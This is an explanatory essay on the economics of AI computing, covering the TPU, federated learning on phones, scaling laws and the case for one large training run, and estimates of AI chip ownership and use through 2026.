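
*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that Google discussed special processors for its data centers as early as 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could benefit could run almost for free on spare capacity in its existing servers. In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognizing the speech, it would have to double its data centers. Meeting that demand with conventional processors would have been very expensive.

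Google therefore started an urgent project to build a chip that would do inference at a tenth of the cost of GPUs, and bought ordinary GPUs for training in the meantime. It designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, and was using it by 2015. The chip contained 65,536 small multipliers for 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which is usually precise enough for inference and takes much less energy than the decimal arithmetic used in training. On Google's workloads, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processor and GPU of the time, partly because Google's services had to answer within a strict time limit, which kept the GPU from working at full capacity.

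Since this was inference, phones could in principle have done the work separately, but a data center could process many requests together. For one network of the most common type, the TPU handled 200 requests in a batch, reading each parameter from memory once instead of 200 times. A phone with one user has no such batch. Concentrating demand in one large company also brought economies of scale, because Google had enough demand to justify designing its own chip and a smaller company would not have.

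### Link speeds inside a 2026 cluster

The links between accelerators, the GPUs, TPUs and other chips that do neural-network arithmetic, have become much faster since 2013. Cloud companies are now installing large numbers of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Each GPU has 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction to the others in its rack. Links between racks are slower. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists network cards of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second for these systems. The next generation, Rubin, doubles both speeds, to 1.8 terabytes per second each way within the rack and, according to NVIDIA, 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second per GPU between racks.

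At these nominal speeds, sending the 8 gigabytes from the billion-parameter example takes about 9 milliseconds inside a GB300 rack and 80 milliseconds between racks. On Rubin, the same transfers take about 4 and 40 milliseconds. Sending the data over the home connection in the table takes 18 minutes.

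## Data collected centrally or left on phones, 2016 to 2026

If phones and home computers held the best training data, and that data were too bulky or too private to move, developers would have a reason to send the model to those devices and do part of the training there, despite their slow connections. In the late 2010s many engineers expected computing to move to where the data was, and Google tried this with the keyboard app on Android phones.

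### The forecast for edge computing

Shi and Dustdar (2016), in *The Promise of Edge Computing*, gave the example of a self-driving car, whose cameras record a great deal of video. If the car had to send this video to the cloud, the answer would come back too late. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 3 meters during a 0.1-second delay. Shi and Dustdar thought local processing could also help with bandwidth costs and privacy. Satyanarayanan (2017), in *The Emergence of Edge Computing*, described placing computing and storage close to phones and sensors so that services could respond quickly and keep working through short cloud outages.

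*What Edge Computing Means for Infrastructure and Operations Leaders* (van der Meulen, 2018) reports that companies created and processed around 10 percent of their data outside a traditional data center or cloud. The research firm Gartner predicted that this share would reach 75 percent by 2025. In *Will 75% of Data Processing Happen at the Edge?* (2019), Santhosh Rao of Gartner is reported as arguing that streaming everything to a data center becomes less efficient as the volume and speed of data increase.

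It is unclear whether the prediction came true, because no sound measurement of the 2025 figure appears to exist. The vendor Cerium Networks wrote in *Edge Data Management Is Critical in Today's Operations* that multiple sources had confirmed it, but an undated article in Structured Cabling News said that 95 percent of data was in centralized data centers. Gartner now expects the share outside them to exceed two-thirds by 2028, according to ZEDEDA's *Gartner® Predicts 2026*. A lower forecast for a later date would be odd if companies had reached 75 percent in 2025, but the two forecasts may not be comparable, since the new one covers "enterprise-managed" data and the old one "enterprise-generated" data.

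Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to where training happens, because most data is never kept. The market researcher IDC estimated that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes (64.2 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2020 and kept less than 2 percent of it into 2021, according to *75% of Enterprise Data Created at the Edge by 2025?* (2021).

Developers train large language models on trillions or tens of trillions of tokens of text. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens come to 40 terabytes, less than a billionth of the data IDC counted for 2020. A link of 100 gigabits per second can move that in under an hour. Even at the price Jim Gray gave for 2003, a dollar per gigabyte, sending it would have cost $40,000. The argument that data is too bulky to send to a data center is strong for video from millions of cars, but it doesn't apply to text.

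### Federated averaging

Privacy was a better reason to leave text where it was. People type passwords and private messages on their phones, and may not want a company to store them. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on users' devices. Its standard method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and works as follows:

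1. A server picks some of the available phones at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, usually making many small updates before it contacts the server again.
3. Each phone sends its changed copy back.
4. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and starts the next round from the result.

If phone k returns the parameters w_k after training on n_k examples, and the phones in the round have n examples in total, the new model is

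w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. A phone with 300 sentences moves it to 0.54 and a phone with 100 sentences moves it to 0.46. The new value is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52.

Federated averaging trains copies of a model separately and then averages their parameters, which works because all the copies start each round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the averaged model performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either original.

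Training more between uploads can reduce the number of uploads needed. In a simulation with 100 participants and digits evenly mixed among them, a model that recognized handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy when each participant calculated one gradient per round, but only 18 when each made many updates per round. When most participants had examples of only two digits, the one-gradient method needed 483 rounds, while the many-update method needed 173 at its best setting and 1,000 at another. Differences between users' data can therefore cancel most of the reduction, but they don't always. When Shakespeare's plays were divided by speaking role, making many updates per round cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, perhaps because some roles have a great many lines.

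Adding participants helped much less than adding work for each one. With evenly mixed digits, ten participants per round reached the target in 18 rounds and a hundred reached it in 16. The same weakness affects DiLoCo, a later variant for linking distant clusters, whose results get worse as the number of separate copies grows, according to Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*

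### Google's keyboard

Google used the method to train a model that suggests the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes the model, which had 1.4 million parameters and took up 1.4 megabytes on the phone. Training took four to five days and 3,000 rounds, with 100 to 500 phones reporting in each round. Altogether, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences. A phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and it needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

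For comparison, Google trained an identical model on its servers with 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. The older keyboard model in the table predicted words from counts of short word sequences.

| Test | Word counts | Trained on servers | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first guesses, text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
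| Correct first guesses, logged text | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Correct first guesses, live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions tapped, live use | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

The phones had better data for predicting what people type. Google's logs contained only short phrases typed in Google's own apps, while the phones also stored text from other apps. The model trained on phones used less than a tenth as many sentences as the model trained on the logs, but it predicted text from phones slightly better. In live use, the relative gain was only about 1 percent, and users tapped its suggestions no more often. The two training runs also used somewhat different procedures. Most of the improvement over the old keyboard came from switching to a neural network, which Google could have done without training on phones.

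The privacy benefit was also weaker than it looked. The phones kept the text but sent back updated model parameters, which contain information about the text. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that someone who saw the updates could recover a user's typed words with high accuracy, and often whole sentences. Google has since added encryption that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates, and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the finished model hardly depends on any one person's data.

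As in volunteer computing, control stayed central, because Google chose the model, decided which phones took part and distributed the result.

### Why phones trained only small models

McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters is 20 megabytes and takes at least 20 seconds to send. A billion-parameter model is 4 gigabytes and takes at least 67 minutes. Training rounds run one after another, so 3,000 rounds with the larger model would require at least 139 days of uploading, not counting computation.

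Ro and Breiner (2022), in *Scaling Language Model Size in Cross-Device Federated Learning*, used compression to train a language model of 21 million parameters with about a tenth of the usual upload, a reduction that would cut the 139 days to two weeks. But by 2024, Google's engineers found that the main bottleneck had moved to the phones' memory and computing power (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*). A billion parameters and their gradient take up 8 gigabytes of memory on a phone that is also running other apps.

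The models in use therefore stayed small. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each. A year later, Daly and colleagues still thought practical systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters.

Phones are also an unreliable source of computation. In one training run for a Japanese keyboard model, which Google reported in 2026, 35.5 million phones met the conditions for taking part at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones were more likely to take part if they were available often or at hours when few others were, so the training data came from an unrepresentative group.

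Google dealt with these problems by moving the training off the phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The data goes to servers with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to keep even the operator from reading what is inside. A phone releases its data only for particular programs, which Google must publish. For the Japanese model, Google collected uploads from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used them all. As few as 14 servers did the training that phones had done in groups of 6,500 per round.

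An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as fast with it as with the old model, and its measured loss of privacy was a third as large. Google still calls this federated learning, because in 2024 it redefined the term around the user's control of the data instead of where the computation runs. But the best-known example of training on phones now does most of its computing in a data center, and its models have at most 10 million parameters. Protected hardware also has known security weaknesses, so it doesn't fully settle the privacy question.

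### The largest federated language models

Institutions with powerful computers have used federated learning to train much larger models. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, report two projects at United States national laboratories. In one, the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) further trained Meta's Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They tested the system on recent research papers, divided evenly among the laboratories, and then used it for proprietary data that could not leave the site that held it.

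In the other project, four supercomputers with more than 1,700 GPUs adapted a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to chemistry. Each site had different kinds of chemistry task, and the combined model did better than any model trained at one site alone. This is good evidence that federated training can use data that nobody is allowed to pool, but not that it can run on phones. Even on the supercomputers, the wait in each job queue could be longer than the training.

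In federated training, researchers usually start from a pretrained language model and exchange only a small set of trainable parameters, according to *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026). In *FlowerTune* (2025), this let participants adapt models of 24 billion parameters, but each participant needed a data-center GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. Even a 7-billion-parameter model took about 22 gigabytes of memory per participant.

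Federated pretraining, in which participants jointly train a model through the long first stage of learning from general text, remains much smaller in scale. *FedLore* (2026) covers models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each participant processed about 20 million tokens (100 rounds of 50 steps, with 16 passages of 256 tokens in each step). Processing 10 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 such participants, and averaging that many copies of the model would probably work badly.

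### Why public text favored the center

Developers of large language models could get most of their text without collecting it from phones. They typically use web pages, books, code repositories and research papers (Gartner, 2026). A company can copy this text to one place and reuse it for every later model.

A developer that collects text centrally has to clean it only once. Web pages contain menus, spam and duplicate passages, and engineers write filters to remove them. The cost of this work is fixed, so a large developer can spread it over many models and users. Cleaning text left on phones is harder because engineers can't read it, so they can't easily see, for example, that a million phones hold the same forwarded joke.

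But a fixed cost only favors doing the work once, and the result can be shared between companies. C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, is public. Xu and colleagues pretrained their keyboard models on half of its multilingual version before training them on phones, which saved about 1,000 rounds of phone training. The experiments in *FedLore* also used C4, so even federated pretraining research relied on text already collected and cleaned centrally. Public collections reduce the largest companies' data advantage, but smaller companies still need the hardware to train on them.

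### How much user feedback helps

A company that runs a popular service can also learn from what its users ask, which answers they reject and where they give up. If better models attract more users, who supply more feedback, one company could in principle pull steadily ahead.

Some evidence suggests that such data matters. In 2024, Daly and colleagues described users' instructions as crucial for the later stage of training, when a language model learns to do what people ask. They also cited early experiments in which large general models could not yet match the keyboard suggestions of models trained on users' own typing. In a narrow task, data from the setting where a model will be used can evidently make up for a good deal of model size.

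The keyboard results also suggest limits to the value of more data. The 7.5 billion logged sentences worked no better than 600 million that were more typical, so relevance mattered more than volume. Pretraining on more public text eventually stopped improving the keyboard models. When Google gained access to more phones' data in 2026, it used that access to strengthen privacy, and typing speed did not measurably change.

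A larger service has a real advantage with rare problems but little advantage with common ones. If a company wants to know which of two answers people prefer on average, 10,000 independent ratings give a standard error of about half a percentage point. A million ratings reduce it to a twentieth of a point, an improvement that few users would notice. But a fault that appears once in a million conversations will occur about once in a service with a million conversations and about a hundred times in one with a hundred million.

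All the measurements here come from keyboard models thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. No public experiment seems to have compared the same chatbot trained on feedback from one million users and from a hundred million. The feedback advantage is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the advantages of copied text and fast links. It also depends more on who controls the training than on where the data is kept, since Google could learn from typing on phones without first collecting the text.

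Private data may become more valuable. Daly and colleagues noted concerns that developers had used up the public text, and Gartner expects AI-generated material to end up in nearly all the usual sources. Phones hold a lot of text that people wrote themselves, and Google's new keyboard system shows that a company can learn from that text while training on its own servers.

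## Why one large training run beats many small ones, 2020 to 2026

Fast links inside a data center let developers train one model on thousands of chips, but the same chips could instead have trained a thousand smaller models independently. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published measurements that let developers estimate in advance how much better the single large model would be.

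### How loss falls with scale

The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Researchers average this over a large body of text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, text or computation. Doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5 percent if there was enough text. Ten times as much computation, used efficiently, cut it by about 11 percent. Developers could now fit a curve to small runs and extend it to a very large one, which made the large run less risky.

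Kaplan and colleagues thought most additional computation should go into larger models and only a little into more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that both should grow at the same rate. They blamed the disagreement partly on a training schedule that Kaplan's group had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. They summarized their results in a formula:

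L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the loss due to limited training text.

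DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, limited text added 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size added only 0.05, so the model was too large for its training data. With about the same computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

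DeepMind's published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published graph, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the published constants less accurate. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice to increase model size and training text together.

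### One run against a thousand

Suppose a developer can afford 10^25 FLOP and has to choose between one run and a thousand separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the budget fixes the product of N and D. The best split is the one where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point moving a little computation from parameters to text, or back, gains nothing. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, this gives:

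| | One run of 10^25 FLOP | Each run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Training tokens | 14 trillion | 323 billion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Predicted loss | 1.85 | 2.14 |

The thousand small models together use the same amount of computation as the single large one, but each of them is worse. The large model's loss of 1.85 means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 16 percent on (geometric) average, compared with 12 percent for a small model with a loss of 2.14. No model can reduce its loss below E, and each small model's loss is nearly three times as far above E as the large model's.

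The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give 1.91 and 2.14. They imply a very different large model, with 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens, but the gap only shrinks from 0.29 to 0.23. Both results extend the formula well beyond the runs used to fit it, which had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local fits to data that can change in other conditions. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the gap is probably not accurate to two decimal places.

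Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 below Gopher's, yet it answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0 percent. On college mathematics, however, Chinchilla scored 32 percent, below Gopher's 37 percent. A gap of 0.29, about five times as large, would probably matter a great deal, but the formula can't predict which tasks only the large model could do.

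### What combining small models can recover

The owner of the thousand models can average their predictions, which reduces errors that differ from model to model but not errors they all share. If 5-billion-parameter models are too small to learn some pattern, averaging a thousand of them won't capture it either.

The benefit of averaging more models also shrinks quickly. Averaging S similar models gives about 1 − 1/S of the improvement from averaging an unlimited number. Two models give half of it, ten give 90 percent, and a thousand give 99.9 percent.

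Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared ensembles of two or three models with one larger model trained with the same total computation. Most of the ensembles had higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, because the benefit of averaging shrinks more slowly with size than the benefit of using a larger model. If those trends continue, splitting the computation among several models will eventually give lower loss than training one larger model.

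That crossover would come at a much larger model size for a thousand models than for two. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula, the benefit of averaging falls as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. If γ = 0.15 and α = 0.34, the models in a thousand-way split would have to be about 400 times larger than those in a two-way split to beat a single model. This factor ranges from about 80 to 3,300 over the measured values of γ, so it is only a rough guide.

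Theory also mostly favors one large model over many small ones. Ruben (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, proved that, for a simplified kind of model, dividing a fixed number of parameters among more models raises the lowest achievable error. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that groups of neural networks performed about as well as one larger network with the same total number of parameters. This result doesn't show that the single network is better, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer the group.

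The main exception arises when text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. For a single model, the fitted curve gives a loss of 3.60 at 300 million parameters and never falls below 3.43, however large the model becomes. Averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with better training settings. Averaging only three models was enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

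An improvement of 0.26 is almost as large as the gap between the one run and the thousand, but subtracting it from that gap would be a mistake, because larger models in Kim and colleagues' experiment soon ran out of new text, while the 10^25 run has 14 trillion tokens. The experiment may be a better guide to the future than the table, though, since Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 percent a year and training computation by a factor of four. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found a similar pattern with 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe without averaging reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more computation. With averaging and better settings, they got below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP.

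This exception gives developers some reason to spread training over several sites, because separately trained models don't need a fast link to one another. But a handful of models yields most of the benefit, and the best recipe also makes each model larger, so developers have little reason to spread training over thousands of small machines.

Another option is to train each small model on a different subject. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) divided a text collection into 64 domains, such as scientific and legal writing, and trained a specialist for each. The combined system had 22.4 billion parameters, or 350 million per specialist, and matched a single model trained with 2.5 times as much computation. This is the best evidence against the rule that one large run beats many small ones. However, the specialists were tiny by 2026 standards. Dividing the text at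 random also did not work well, so the benefit came from specialization and not from having many models.

*The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) estimates a much larger benefit, but only as an upper limit on what choosing among models could achieve. Its fitted lower limit on loss falls from 2.21 for single models to 1.25 for groups of up to 71. The lower figure assumes an oracle that always picks whichever model did best on each piece of text, which nobody can do without already knowing the answer.

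Trained models can also vote on answers. *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, 2024) found that many votes from smaller language models could match or beat one answer from a larger model on some tasks. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reported that mixed groups of small models were 10 to 20 points more accurate than their best member when the members were weak.

The large model can vote too, by answering the same question several times. In *Aviary* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained for two scientific tasks. With voting, it beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one task, however many answers each model gave, but it could not keep up on the other once Claude also voted. Voting can make up for a lot of a small model's disadvantage on questions with short, easily compared answers, but a fair comparison must give both models the same budget for answering.

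### Training as a fixed cost

A developer pays for training once, and copying the resulting parameters costs almost nothing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, or roughly 23 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $46 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even at Jim Gray's 2003 price of a dollar per gigabyte, sending a copy would cost $810.

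The training cost comes to $46 per user with a million users and 46 cents with 100 million. A thousand companies could each spend $46,000 on their own small model, or pool the money for the large run and each take a copy of a better one. They would have to agree on what to train, and in practice one large company usually pays and decides.

This economy of scale favors a small number of training runs, but copies of a trained model can still run in many places and have many owners. For example, Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1, so other companies could use the model without paying to train it.

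Running the model still costs money for every user. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N FLOP per token and running it takes about 2N, so a training run uses as much computation as processing three times the number of tokens in its training text. For the 10^25 FLOP run, that is 43 trillion tokens. If each user needs a million tokens a year (an invented figure), serving 43 million users for a year takes as much computation as the training did. Beyond that point, adding users no longer lowers the cost per user by much.

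A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla formula recommends. Such a model costs more to train than a larger one with the same loss, but each answer costs less. Kim and colleagues report that developers who want cheap inference use up to about 2,000 training tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

### Limits on a single run

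Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 percent of the loss above E. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the predicted loss by 0.13, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by only 0.05. Ten companies that each train with 10^25 FLOP would therefore each do almost as well on this measure as one company that combined all their hardware. Scaling laws give large developers a considerable advantage over small ones but little reason to merge into one company.

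The number of chips that can usefully work on one run is also limited. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) modeled three-month runs on the hardware of the time and found that chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run reaches about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's own account of the work puts the limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

A larger training run is harder to split across chips if it has to finish in the same amount of time. Doubling both a model's parameters and its training text quadruples the computation. Unless the batches also grow, it doubles the number of steps, so each step must take half as long. The developer has to add chips and give each one a smaller piece of the work, until moving data between chips takes longer than the calculations.

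Beyond that lies a limit that more chips can't overcome. Data must pass through the model's layers in order, and every exchange between chips takes a minimum time, t_latency. With 20 tokens per parameter, B tokens in a batch and n layers, a run of length t_train can finish only if

N ≤ (t_train × B) / (80 × n × t_latency)

Epoch AI estimated an upper limit on the size of a training run by assuming three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, a model with 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The limit came to roughly 400 trillion parameters, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Larger batches or fewer layers would raise it. If developers can enlarge batches as fast as one 2024 experiment suggests, chips would stay busy in runs of up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought better links between chips could make training runs at most 100 times larger.

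The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 1/400 of Epoch AI's efficiency limit. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit in around three years, but at the growth rate it reported, four to five times a year, that would take about four years, until 2028. A developer with more computation than one run can use might then train several models at once. Each run could still use 2,000 times as much computation as the 10^25 FLOP run in the table, so the limit would not bring back training on small machines.

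### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The formula predicts a model's loss after training on existing text. By 2026, developers of the most capable models also used much computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. They also had finished models use more computation per question, by reasoning at length or trying several answers. A model's loss on web text therefore predicted its final ability less well than in 2022.

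Both changes make capability depend less on one tightly connected run. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts. The machines that do this need new parameters from time to time, but only the machines that update the model have to exchange gradients at every step.

Longer answers also weaken the fixed-cost advantage. If the same questions take a hundred times as many tokens to answer, 430,000 users of the 10^25 model, rather than 43 million, are enough to use as much computation in a year as its training did. The owner then needs a lot of hardware just to answer questions. That work, like all inference, is easy to divide among machines, and a company with a smaller model can use more computation per question to make up part of the difference.

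## Who owns AI computing power and how much sits in phones, 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. These five companies are often called hyperscalers because they own very large data centers. The percentages cover only accelerators made for data centers. Such counts exclude the world's phones, which may have had a similar amount of theoretical computing power.

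### Counting the chips

Chip makers don't publish lists of who bought what, so the ownership figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many accelerators NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had delivered, mostly from company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. An H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator that can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on chip specifications, and real programs may run faster or slower than the ratio suggests.

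The next step is to divide the chips among owners. NVIDIA has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Large buyers also pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less than others. If they buy a share h of the chips at a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

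(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the factor is 1.06. Microsoft, with about 21 percent of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, would therefore get about 22 percent of the chips.

The hyperscalers own around 60 percent of the computing capacity of NVIDIA's AI chips. Their share of the world total is higher because Google and Amazon also design their own chips and keep nearly all of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the world total, excluding smuggled NVIDIA chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

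An apparently earlier version of Epoch AI's ownership estimate gave the hyperscalers about two-thirds of AI computing power, up from about 60 percent. Their share rises by seven or eight points in both versions, so the rise is probably more reliable than the exact level. Ownership is also loosely defined here, because outside investors hold part of some data centers that Epoch AI assigns to a single company.

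Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. About 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Who uses the chips

The company that owns a chip often isn't the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of the computing power five developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. One of the five, SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

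| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. The Anthropic estimate is clearly weaker. Its main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic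 may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of world capacity if 16 million were in operation, or 51 percent if 12 million were. Use was therefore less concentrated than ownership. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used less than a third of them. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest helps run products such as search and advertising. Meta also uses many of its accelerators to choose which posts and ads to show.

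A developer may rent computing power from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. Colossus 1 has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic decides which models to train or run on the chips that SpaceXAI chooses to rent out.

Use of computing power may become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of world capacity and kept growing at OpenAI's 2025 rate, they would have 40 percent in about two and a half years. The calculation relies on only two years of data for OpenAI and even less for Anthropic, and it assumes that suppliers can keep up.

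### The largest sites

AI computing is less concentrated in location than in ownership. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site if they share an owner or operator. Its largest sites at the end of November 2026 were:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
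| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

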